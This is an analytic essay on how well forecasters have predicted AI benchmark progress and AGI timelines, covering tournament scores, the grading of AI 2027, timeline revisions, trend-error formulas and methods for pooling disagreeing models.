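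In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict AI scores on four tests. One was MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best AI system then scored 6.9%. Another was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level. The forecasters gave a probability distribution for the best score on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025.

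Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) compares the first year's forecasts with the results. The forecasters expected 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU, but the best systems reached 50.3% and about 68%. Both results were outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. AI did somewhat better than expected at recognising actions in videos, and somewhat worse at classifying images with small changes designed to fool it.

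If 90% intervals are accurate and the four results are independent, two or more misses should happen about 5% of the time. The MATH and MMLU results were not independent, because better language models raise both scores, so the evidence of overconfidence is weaker than that figure suggests. Hypermind also limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter. Lifland, a participant, thought there was a 40% chance that without the limit his interval would have included the MMLU result, but he was 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile.

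The MATH record also jumped on the day of the deadline. The day before, it was about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have looked slightly too high. A single score on a fixed date is a poor test of a forecast when progress comes in jumps. But the forecasters had also predicted 21% for June 2023, when the record was 69.6%, and 52% for June 2025, which AI systems nearly reached three years early.

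Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) covers the second year, which he had forecast himself in July 2022. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, so neither was a surprise. The users of Metaculus, a website that pools its members' predictions, did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters had a month longer than Steinhardt or the Metaculus users, but the MMLU result again landed far outside their range.

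Steinhardt's reasoning was less accurate than his scores suggest. He forgot that newer AI models would train on more data as well as being larger, which made him too pessimistic. He also overlooked that the next record might come from a model with less specialised mathematical training, which made him too optimistic. With only two results, it is hard to tell whether he scored well through skill or because his errors cancelled out.

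### The tournament and the expert panel

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which supplied the superforecasters' inputs for Cotra's model, had 169 participants and 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts on the 38 questions that have resolved. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome on four AI questions.

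| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test with long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four outcomes had a common cause, faster progress in language models, so they were not independent. If they had been, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, which would be strong evidence against their forecasts. If the outcomes were as closely linked as possible, the chance of all four would equal that of the least likely one, or 1 in 43. For the experts, the same two calculations give about 1 in 500 and 1 in 12. The superforecasters were therefore badly surprised whichever assumption is used, but the experts may only have been unlucky.

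These forecasters overestimated progress in two climate technologies, so they did not underestimate technology in general. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The median superforecaster also expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

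Over all 38 questions, the individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Many questions suited those rules because they concerned quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen.

The institute's standing panel has had similar trouble forecasting AI progress. In late 2025, its median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

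That miss looks worse than it was. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve at least five about 5% of the time. The question also counts the best score by any model, which luck tends to raise. Still, a forecaster who predicts a maximum should allow for that luck.

In April and May 2026 the panel forecast the longest 80% task time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with a horizon of 3.1 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that this left more than seven months for further progress.

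The experts' forecast implies a doubling time of about seven months, which is close to METR's long-run trend but much slower than the pace since 2024. A four-month doubling time would have given 6.4 hours by the end of the year. The experts' median date for an 80% horizon of 8 hours was 2030. At the pace implied by their short-range forecast, the horizon would grow from 3.4 hours to 8 by about September 2027. Unless they had a reason to expect a sharp slowdown, they were too cautious in at least one of the two forecasts.

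### Predictions for 2025

Forecasters who already expected fast progress made smaller errors, and in both directions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. They forecast these values for the end of 2025:

| Measure | Value when asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
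| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 = expert reference) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

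Part of the revenue error came from the survey, which gave an outdated starting figure. The companies' revenue at the end of 2024 was nearer $6.4 billion. Multiplying that by 3.4, the growth the forecasters expected, gives about $22 billion. On a logarithmic scale, the wrong starting figure accounts for almost half of the error, and the wrong growth rate accounts for the rest.

Flaws in the test may explain the SWE-bench miss as much as errors by the forecasters do. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, ones that AI models often failed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of those 138 had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 16% of the whole benchmark, so a system that solved every problem correctly might still have scored below 88%.

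Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well on short-range questions as those who expected them later. In the 2022 tournament, too, accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with people's estimates of long-term risk. So we can't yet tell from a good record over one or two years whose long-range views deserve more trust.

### How fast events followed AI 2027

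The *AI 2027* scenario contained enough dated predictions for its creators to grade it. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates a pace for each measure, where 1 means reality kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means it moved half as fast. It puts the overall pace at about 0.65.

The individual predictions varied widely in accuracy. The scenario predicted that SWE-bench scores would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than the scenario predicted for its leading companies, but its revenue of about $20 billion was slightly above the predicted $18 billion. AI had sped up AI research less than the scenario assumed, mainly because the forecasters had overestimated how much it was already helping when they wrote.

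Progress on the 80% task time horizon ran at either 1.04 or 0.66 times the forecast pace, depending on which forecast curve is used. The 1.04 figure compares reality with a typical run of the forecasting model in which a superhuman coder arrived in March 2027. The 0.66 figure uses the curve the project published, which contained an error. A reader who checked the published graph would have concluded that progress was well behind the forecast, even though the model was almost exactly right on this measure.

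The scenario had AI automating all coding at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 0.65 times the scenario's pace, those 21 months become 32, which moves the date to December 2027. But the overall pace depends on how the graders combine the measures. They averaged by category because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. Taking the median of all 15 instead gives a pace of 0.84 and a date of May 2027, while their lowest average, 0.58, gives April 2028. The project also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which moved its adjusted date to mid-2028.

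In August 2026 the AI Futures Project repeated the exercise and put the pace at 0.7 to 0.9. Faster progress may explain part of the rise, but the project had also dropped some of the older predictions, including inaccurate ones about mid-2025 benchmark scores. The scenario's largest error was in how much public attention AI would get. It also predicted that China would merge its leading AI projects by mid-2026, and the graders saw no sign of that.

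None of this tests whether the project's probabilities were accurate, because a scenario is one path among many. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By the time they published, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Events moved more slowly than in the scenario, which both men had already thought likely.

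### What a changed forecast shows

Forecasts of AGI itself can't be checked against outcomes yet, so people often judge them by how much they have changed. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for the arrival of an AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last row adds the shift of about a year and a half that both reported in April 2026.

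| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | Unknown |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | Unknown |
| November 2020 | 2030 | Unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

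The earliest entries are rough. Kokotajlo's dates for 2018 and early 2020 are later guesses based on the probabilities he gave for human-level AI by 2040, which were 30% and 40%. His 2030 date referred to a "point of no return". In July 2022, Lifland moved his median ten years earlier because he, like the other forecasters, had badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU.

Changes this large show that the early medians rested on little evidence. Anyone who had planned around Kokotajlo's forecast of 2070 would have had to start again within three years. But even a well-calibrated forecaster has to revise forecasts when there is a lot to learn, and probability theory gives the expected size of those revisions.

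Suppose a forecaster gives an event a probability p and then updates correctly until the outcome is known. The forecaster can't predict the direction of the next change, since otherwise he or she would already have made it. The changes are therefore uncorrelated, and their variances add up. The final probability is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, which has a variance of p(1 − p), so

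expected sum of squared changes = p × (1 − p)

For Kokotajlo's 30% in 2018, that is 0.21. His move to 40% adds 0.01. If he then jumped to 80% when his median moved to 2030, that would add another 0.16. He gave no figure for that change, so the 80% is illustrative. The total of 0.17 is still below the 0.21 that a perfectly calibrated forecaster should expect on average by 2040.

A run of revisions in one direction is more suspicious, because it can mean the forecaster is updating too slowly. Lifland moved his median earlier in five successive revisions between 2021 and April 2025. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, all five would go in the same direction one time in 16. This is only weak evidence that he updated too slowly, and his next two revisions moved the median later.

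Median dates also move later as time passes. A forecaster who always gives AGI a 13% chance of arriving in the next year has a median about five years away, so each year that AGI doesn't arrive, the median date moves one year later. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to December 2030 between December 2022 and January 2026, or roughly one year later each year. Several newspapers made the delay look larger by comparing the year his group had previously considered most likely with a new median, or with the new model's output at Lifland's median settings.

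Crowds can also forecast accurately a year ahead while their long-range dates are still unstable. Metaculus users forecast the 2023 test scores well, but Sarma and colleagues report that Metaculus's estimates for general AI moved from about 50 years away to about five by 2025, even for definitions that include robotics. In July 2026, Metaculus listed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system. The AI Impacts survey's date for machines doing every task also moved 13 years between two rounds.

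Only a large number of outcomes can show that forecasts are miscalibrated. *2025 in AI predictions* records that Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, during 2025. None did, but even well-calibrated forecasts made at 60% fail 40% of the time.

Early judgments about which forecast was more accurate can also be premature. Lifland had set his median for a superhuman coder at 2030, later than the old project model's date of December 2028, to allow for unknown mistakes in the model. In August 2026 he wrote that 2030 now looked more accurate. Three months later, his group expected AI to outperform teams of the best human researchers in 2027, which would make even the model's date too late.

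Few scored AI forecasts reach further than three years. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 forecasts from Metaculus with lead times from six months to over six years, and 69 had clear outcomes by June 2023. Forecasters have to use forecasts of other technologies to study errors at ten or twenty years.

### Trend forecasts for 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested the simplest long-range method, extending the average past trend, on historical costs for 53 technologies, including chemicals, computer memory and solar panels. For each past year, they used only the previous few years of data to forecast costs up to 20 years ahead, then compared the forecasts with the actual costs.

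In their basic model, the logarithm of cost changes each year by a constant trend plus a random amount with standard deviation K. A forecast made t years ahead goes wrong in two ways. The random changes over t years add up to a variance of K²·t. The forecaster also has to estimate the trend from m past changes, which gives it an error variance of K²/m, and this error repeats every year. Over t years it contributes t² times as much variance, so the expected squared error is

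K² × (t + t²/m)

When the lead time equals the length of the record, half of the expected squared error comes from not knowing the trend. At longer lead times, most of it does.

For example, suppose a task time horizon has doubled 1.9 times a year on average over seven years, with a standard deviation of one doubling from year to year. The average matches METR's trend since 2019, but the standard deviation is only illustrative.

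| Lead time | Random changes (t) | Error in trend (t²/7) | Standard deviation in doublings | Shift in dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.6 years |
| 3 years | 3 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 1.1 years |
| 7 years | 7 | 7 | 3.7 | 2.0 years |
| 14 years | 14 | 28 | 6.5 | 3.4 years |

The last column divides the error by 1.9 doublings a year. It applies in both directions, towards earlier dates as well as later ones.

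A shorter record makes the forecast much less certain. If the forecaster used only the last two yearly changes, because the trend seemed to have shifted, the standard deviation at seven years would be 5.6 doublings instead of 3.7. The forecaster also has to estimate K from the same few years, so with seven changes a 90% interval must extend 1.94 standard deviations on each side, compared with 1.64 if K were known.

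Farmer and Lafond found that real errors grew somewhat faster than the basic formula predicts, because a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. Allowing for this roughly doubles the variance at long lead times. After they made this correction and divided each error by the technology's own K, the errors for very different technologies followed nearly the same distribution.

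They applied the method to solar panels, whose price had fallen by about 10% a year, with a K of 0.15 in natural logarithms over 33 yearly changes. For 2030, 17 years ahead, the basic formula gives

0.15 × √(17 + 17²/33) ≈ 0.76

The correction raises this to about 1.0. The expected fall is 1.7, a price drop of just over 80%, but that still leaves roughly a 5% chance of panels costing more in 2030 than in 2013.

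The formula applies only partly to AI. It shows that a seven-year record supports a forecast of two or three years much better than one of fifteen. But it assumes a constant true trend, with no feedback from AI research and no ceiling, either of which would add a curvature error that the formula omits. Dollar costs are also comparable from year to year, while METR has changed its tasks twice. Farmer and Lafond kept only technologies that had clearly improved, which excludes those that stalled. The range the formula gives is therefore best treated as a minimum for an AI forecast based on a trend.

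### Intervals built from past errors

A forecaster with a long enough record can estimate uncertainty from past errors instead of a formula. *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting* (Kaack, Apt and colleagues, 2017) uses the US Energy Information Administration's yearly projections of quantities such as oil prices and electricity use. Actual values have sometimes differed from these projections by several hundred per cent.

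The method collects the errors of old projections at each lead time and applies the same spread to the new projection. For example, if past five-year projections of coal use had a typical error of 15%, the new five-year projection gets a standard deviation of 15%, even if the model behind it implies a different spread. For prices, Kaack and colleagues measured errors in logarithms, because a price can triple but can't fall by more than 100%.

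They then tested several versions on years not used in the calculation. The score they used rewards a distribution for being narrow as well as for being centred near the outcome, so making every interval very wide would not score well. A simple bell curve fitted to past errors performed comparatively well. It did better than the agency's own high and low scenarios, which show what happens under different assumptions but do not cover every way a forecast can go wrong.

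There is little data for applying this method to AI. The 2025 survey's forecasts of four percentage scores were off by 7, 20, 13 and 1 points, which gives a typical error of about 12 points. A one-year forecast of 50% on a new test would have a 90% interval of about 30% to 70%. Adding just two more errors, for MATH and MMLU in the surprising year of 2022, widens the interval by about half, to between 19% and 81%. No similar record exists for ten-year forecasts.

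Energy forecasters also predict the same quantities every year, while AI tests stop being useful within a few years and AGI can arrive only once. The more useful lesson for AI is that scenario ranges, and intervals that come only from varying a model's inputs, tend to leave out errors that appear in the historical record. AI forecasters could start building such a record by publishing dated intermediate predictions, as *AI 2027* did.

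### Political forecasts over 25 years

Most forecasts of AGI depend at least partly on expert judgement, and the longest scored record of such judgement comes from politics. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997. The experts had estimated the probability that particular countries would acquire nuclear weapons, and that particular borders would change, within 5, 10 and 25 years.

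Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting border changes. Accuracy on border changes also fell faster as the forecast period lengthened, and specialists had no advantage there even at short range. Long-range skill therefore exists for some subjects, and a specialist advantage at short range helps identify them.

The results depend on a handful of events. Tetlock and colleagues recalculated the scores for alternative histories. The specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons before 2022, but it would have disappeared if a nuclear war had occurred before then.

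Conditions favoured these forecasters because Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that rarely change. AI changes quickly, so the accuracy of AI forecasts should fade sooner. Experts in the 2022 tournament did better than superforecasters on AI, giving the four outcomes an average probability of 25% against the superforecasters' 10%, but those outcomes were closely linked.

The next set of tournament questions resolves in 2030, and one is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts' forecast by nine to one. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters' by only 1.09 to one, which is almost no evidence about which group understood AI better.

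## What disagreement between models measures and how to combine it

Published models of AI progress disagree by even more than the superforecasters and experts did about Bostrom. Anyone who has to act on such forecasts must decide how much uncertainty the gap represents and whether to merge the numbers into one. Take three invented models of the same milestone:

| Chance of the milestone | By 2030 | By 2035 |
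|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 85% |
| Model B | 20% | 50% |
| Model C | 5% | 20% |

The three models' estimates of the chance by 2030 range from 5% to 60%. That range only shows how far apart these models are, and the chance itself may lie outside it. The range would show how uncertain we are if somebody had chosen the models to cover every serious possibility, each in proportion to its plausibility. But researchers publish the AI forecasting models they have the time, data and interest to build.

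### What a set of models is a sample of

Climate scientists call such a collection an "ensemble of opportunity". Tebaldi and Knutti, in *The use of the multi-model ensemble in probabilistic climate projections*, explain that it is hard to derive probabilities from one because nobody can yet check the long-range projections, the models depend on one another, and their makers have tuned them. Knutti (2007) describes the climate ensemble as a "collection of best guesses" rather than an attempt to explore extremes, so he thinks its spread is more likely to understate the uncertainty than to overstate it.

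The meaning of the spread also depends on how the models relate to reality. If they are scattered around the truth, like repeated measurements of the same table, each added model makes the average more reliable. If reality instead behaves like one more member of the set, as likely to fall near the edge as any of the models, adding models describes the range better but doesn't shrink it. Some climate scientists reject the claim that their ensemble is too narrow, because they think the claim assumes the wrong one of these two relationships.

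The ten oil-price models that Draper studied show how much the choice matters. Their forecasts averaged $39, with a standard deviation of $8. If the models were scattered around the truth, the standard error of the average would be 8 ÷ √10, or about $2.50, giving a 90% range of about $35 to $43. If the actual price was instead like one more model's forecast, the wider range of $27 to $51 would apply. The actual price of $13 fell below both ranges because the models had made much the same mistake.

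The IPCC (2007), the United Nations' climate science panel, makes the benefit of averaging conditional on this point. It expects the average of several models to beat the individual models to the extent that their errors are independent. Suppose that each of n models has an error with standard deviation σ, and that the errors of any two have a correlation ρ. Then

visible spread between the models = σ × √(1 − ρ)

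typical error of their average = σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If ten models have independent errors, their average is typically off by about a third of the visible spread. If their errors have a correlation of 0.75, the visible spread falls to half of σ, the typical error of a single model, while the typical error of the average rises to 0.88σ, nearly twice the spread. Shared errors make the models agree more closely while making their average less accurate, and the spread alone can't show whether the errors are shared.

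There is good reason to suspect that AI forecasting models share errors. Several models based on computing power take their estimate of how much is required from Cotra's work, and both her original model and Davidson's semi-informative priors left out AI's contribution to its own development. If every model omits a mechanism, the spread between their forecasts does not reflect it, even if it matters a great deal.

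The spread can also be too wide. A forecaster who kept the S-curve with a ceiling below four hours, after AI models had passed that ceiling, would be including a refuted possibility. Mixing forecasts of different milestones can also widen the spread, since part of the gap then comes from the difference in milestones. Removing poor models is reasonable, but a forecaster could use it to remove unwelcome dates. A fair reason to drop a model is a fault that would disqualify it whatever date it gave, such as the original *AI 2027* model's response to a starting value of 15 nanoseconds.

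### Leaving model-land

Thompson and Smith, who work on forecasting for weather, energy and humanitarian aid, make the strongest challenge to treating model output as probability in *Escape from model-land* (2019). "Model-land" is their name for a hypothetical world in which researchers test simulations against other simulations and know their equations perfectly. They argue that anyone who reads a simulation's frequencies as real-world probabilities is making an unstated expert judgement that the model's structure is perfect.

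Varying the inputs doesn't solve this problem. A forecaster can put a probability distribution over the possible values of an uncertain parameter because those values are numbers. But a model's structure is a function, and Thompson and Smith say it is not at all clear how to put a relevant distribution over possible functions. They also don't see why combining the distributions from several imperfect models should produce the right one.

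They support this with what they call the Hawkmoth Effect, in which a tiny error in the equations for a chaotic system eventually makes the forecast useless, even if the starting conditions are perfect. The better-known Butterfly Effect has the same result but starts with a tiny error in the starting conditions. Most AI forecasting models aren't chaotic, so this part of the argument applies to them only by analogy. These models are sensitive to structure for a different reason. In the speeding-up curve, raising an exponent from 1 to 1.15 was enough to produce an infinite task time horizon within 40 months.

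Thompson and Smith also worry about events that a model cannot produce, which they call Big Surprises. Many central banks used economic models with no financial sector, and those models may have ruled out a banking collapse like the one in 2007 and 2008. They think adding the missing part after each failure does not justify confidence in the next forecast.

They propose two approaches, depending on the task. In "weather-like" tasks, forecasters can compare many predictions with outcomes while a model is still in use and learn how far ahead its predictions are useful. In "climate-like" tasks, the outcome arrives long after the model has been replaced, so experts have to judge how well it represents reality and state its known limits. AI forecasts become climate-like quickly because their models are soon replaced. The AI Futures Project, for example, replaced its April 2025 model that December.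 Forecasters can test such a model against next year's benchmark results while people still use it, but not against outcomes in 2035.

The IPCC's 2013 assessment is an example of the second way out. Its climate models produced a central 90% range for global temperature in 2100, but according to Thompson and Smith, the lead authors judged that the real temperature had only about a two-thirds chance of falling inside that range. They moved more than 20 percentage points of probability outside it, far more than most refinements of a model would.

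If the distribution is a bell curve, this judgement makes its standard deviation 1.7 times as large. If an AI model gives a 90% range of 2 to 20 years until a milestone, and the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, the same adjustment would widen the range at both ends, to between about 11 months and 45 years. 1.7 may not be the right factor for AI, where the models are younger and less tested, but leaving the range unchanged means choosing a factor of 1.

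### Two rules for pooling

Expert judgement can also set the weights when a forecaster pools several models. The simplest rule averages their probabilities. With equal weights, models A, B and C give an average of (60 + 20 + 5) ÷ 3, or about 28%, by 2030 and about 52% by 2035.

This rule is correct when exactly one of the models is true and each weight is the probability that its model is the true one. The average then follows from the rules of probability. It also reflects minority views. Even if models B and C both gave a 0% chance by 2030, model A's one-third weight would keep the pooled chance at 20%.

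The other common rule takes the geometric mean of the odds. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 60% is 1.5, 20% is 0.25 and 5% is about 0.053. The geometric mean of three numbers is the cube root of their product:

pooled odds by 2030 = (1.5 × 0.25 × 0.053)^(1/3) ≈ 0.27

pooled probability = 0.27 ÷ 1.27 ≈ 21%

The same calculation gives 53% by 2035. Averaging log odds makes sense when the forecasts are based on the same evidence and each one's log odds are too high or too low by a random amount, because averaging lets those errors cancel. It therefore works better for combining forecasts from analysts who have studied the same facts than for combining forecasts from incompatible theories of AI progress.

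The geometric mean gives confident forecasts more influence than the ordinary average does. If model C's chance of the milestone by 2030 dropped from 5% to 1%, the ordinary average would fall by about one percentage point, but the geometric result would fall from 21% to 13%. If any model gives exactly 0%, the pooled chance is 0% regardless of the others. In the example with five curves, the capped curve never reaches the milestone, so it could reduce the pooled chance to 0% by itself.

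Pooling each date separately can also produce figures that contradict one another. The three models give chances of 25%, 30% and 15% for arrival between 2031 and 2035. The geometric rule pools these into 23%, but its pooled chances for arrival by 2030 and by 2035 differ by 32 points. The ordinary average gives 23% by either calculation. A forecaster who prefers the geometric approach can avoid the contradiction by pooling the models' chances for each of three periods (up to 2030, 2031 to 2035, and later) and rescaling the results to add up to 100%. This gives 23% by 2030 and 51% by 2035.

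Neither rule is best in every case. Genewein and colleagues recommend ensembling methods for AI forecasts, but climate researchers have used ensembles for much longer without settling which rule is best. In 2007 the IPCC could not yet recommend one way to turn its models' results into probabilities. It advised researchers to tell users what each method assumes and how much the results depend on those assumptions. For the three models, the choice of rule changes the 2030 figure by seven points and the 2035 figure by one.

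### Weight for what no model contains

Both rules still assume that the answer lies somewhere among the models. A forecaster can drop that assumption by reserving some weight for the possibility that all three are wrong. If that weight is 20%, and the forecaster's best guess in that case is 15% by 2030 and 35% by 2035, then

chance by 2030 = 0.8 × 28.3% + 0.2 × 15% ≈ 26%

chance by 2035 = 0.8 × 51.7% + 0.2 × 35% ≈ 48%

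Both figures fall only because the guesses of 15% and 35% are below the averages they are added to. If the forecaster thought a missing mechanism would probably speed AI up, and so guessed 40% for 2030 instead of 15%, the pooled figure would rise to 31%. Even with the original guess of 15%, someone who had trusted only model C would go from 5% to 7%.

Forecasters who reserve probability for their model being wrong can easily account only for delays. Cotra reserved some for all her anchors being too low, and Davidson reserved some for AGI being impossible. Both adjustments could only make the forecasts later. Neither covered a route to AI that was cheaper or faster than the model allowed, although the largest later correction to Cotra's inputs was for faster algorithmic progress.

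The size of the reserve should reflect how often comparable forecasts have missed. The Hypermind forecasters missed on two of four forecasts, which is too small a sample to determine the size but makes a reserve of zero hard to defend.

### How models could earn their weights

Equal weights are a starting point that we can update as results come in. Suppose the three models also give probabilities for a test result next year: 50% from model A, 30% from model B and 20% from model C. If the result occurs, we should multiply each model's weight by the probability it gave, then rescale the weights so they sum to 1. If the result does not occur, we should do the same with the probabilities that it would not, which are 50%, 70% and 80%.

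| Outcome next year | Weights of A, B and C | Chance by 2030 | Chance by 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet known | 33%, 33%, 33% | 28% | 52% |
| The result occurs | 50%, 30%, 20% | 37% | 62% |
| It does not occur | 25%, 35%, 40% | 24% | 47% |

The method works only if the models disagree about something people can check soon. Models that fit the past equally well often give similar forecasts for the following year, so their weights would barely change. Sarma and colleagues note that weighting forecasters by their record can substantially improve accuracy, but they consider extending it to long-range questions an open problem. They recommend tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, partly to gather the records this requires.

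Counting each published model once also gives more weight to whoever publishes the most versions. If the makers of model A released a near-copy, an equal-weight average of the four models would give 36% by 2030 instead of 28%, even though there was no new evidence. A forecaster can prevent this by first giving each family of models a weight, then dividing it among the family's members.

Weighting models by their past accuracy may still be wrong for a particular decision. *The Forecast Trap* (2022) constructs cases in which a very accurate model leads to much worse outcomes than a less accurate one, so a decision-maker who always follows the most accurate model can keep getting mediocre results. In AI, a fitted trend might predict next year's scores better than any simulation but not help a government estimate the effects of a limit on computing power.

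### How one forecaster departs from his own model

Forecasters who build models often adjust the output before they state a view. The AI Futures Project reports that in Lifland's all-things-considered forecast of January 2026, meaning his own final judgement, his median for the Automated Coder was about a year and a half later than the AI Futures Model's. His median for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was about a year and a half earlier than the model's.

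He moved the second date earlier because the model left out two things that would speed up the later stage: AI that automates computer hardware research and AI that automates the wider economy. Together, the two adjustments shortened the interval between the milestones by about three years. A single correction for "model uncertainty", such as adding two years to every date, could not have shortened the interval.

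In April 2025 he had adjusted his date for the superhuman coder to be later than the model's. He allowed for the possibility of unknown mistakes, a poor framework and missing factors, and he gave some weight to other models and rules of thumb, which generally gave later dates.

Reserving weight for the possibility that a model is wrong moves the median in the same way. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance of an event by 2028, and the forecaster assigns the model 70% of the weight. If the chance is only 20% when the model is wrong, the combined chance is 41%, so the median falls after 2028.

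Such adjustments reintroduce the forecaster's judgement and any bias in it. The forecaster may also have chosen the model's inputs, and could then correct for a problem that those inputs already cover. Naming the missing mechanism guards against this better than a general allowance. Researchers can add hardware research to a later version of the model and check whether it shortens the interval by roughly as much as Lifland expected.

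### The argument for broad timelines

The philosopher Toby Ord applies similar reasoning to the disagreement between people. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, he argues that most of us should have neither "short" nor "long" timelines, meaning expected dates for transformative AI, but a wide distribution over both. His argument can be laid out in four steps:

1. Well-informed, intelligent people disagree greatly about when transformative AI will arrive.
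2. They come from different fields, with different evidence and methods, and no individual is in a good position to judge between them all.
3. Someone who holds a narrow range must therefore think that these peers hardly ever see more clearly, when in fact they do so about half the time.
4. So the reasonable response to lasting disagreement is a broad distribution.

Ord adds that many of the experts already give a wide range of dates. Early in 2026 Kokotajlo, one of the best-known advocates of early dates, thought 2028 was the most likely single year for AI to match top experts, but he gave only a 27% chance of its happening by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years ahead.

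The third step is the weakest because it treats the people who disagree as equals, when some have better evidence and should get more weight. METR, for example, examined internal data at Anthropic that outsiders have never seen. A forecaster who has spent years testing an argument may also have good grounds for trusting it over a colleague's impression.

But a forecast can stay broad even when the models are weighted unequally. Giving model A 60% of the weight, model B 30% and model C 10% raises the chance by 2030 from 28% to about 43%, and the chance by 2035 from 52% to 68%. Almost a third of the probability still falls after 2035. Swapping the weights of A and C gives 15% and 36%. The objection therefore affects where the distribution is centred more than how broad it is, unless the evidence justifies giving nearly all the weight to one model.

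Counting the experts also overstates how many independent opinions there are. In February 2025 Kokotajlo moved his median from 2027 to 2028, mainly because an argument by Lifland and Jurkovic had convinced him. Lifland had moved his own from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024, at least partly because he had spent a lot of time with people who expected earlier dates. In 2021 he had leaned towards later dates because he assumed that people drawn to AI safety are biased or selected towards early ones. As with models, experts can agree because of shared influences and still be wrong.

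Ord warns against two ways of misusing a broad distribution. A government minister might plan around whichever credible date is most convenient and ignore the substantial chance that it is wrong. Or officials might wait for the uncertainty to clear, which is unlikely to happen before AI has transformed the world.

He recommends hedging against transformative AI arriving early, when the world would be least prepared, while continuing some slow projects. He puts the chance that it arrives within five years at about one in five, so a book that takes five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of the value it would have if there were no risk of the book coming too late.

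### Planning without an agreed probability

Some analysts think uncertainty this deep calls for robust decision-making, a family of methods from policy analysis that starts with possible plans instead of a forecast. Analysts test each plan against many different futures, look for the conditions in which it fails, and revise it until it does tolerably well in most of them.

The RAND review by Sarma and colleagues recommends something similar for AGI. Three language models, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, drafted most of its text under the researchers' direction. The drafts contained false citations and overstated claims, which the researchers say they corrected. They saw no sign that these errors biased the analysis in one direction, but stayed alert to blind spots the models might share.

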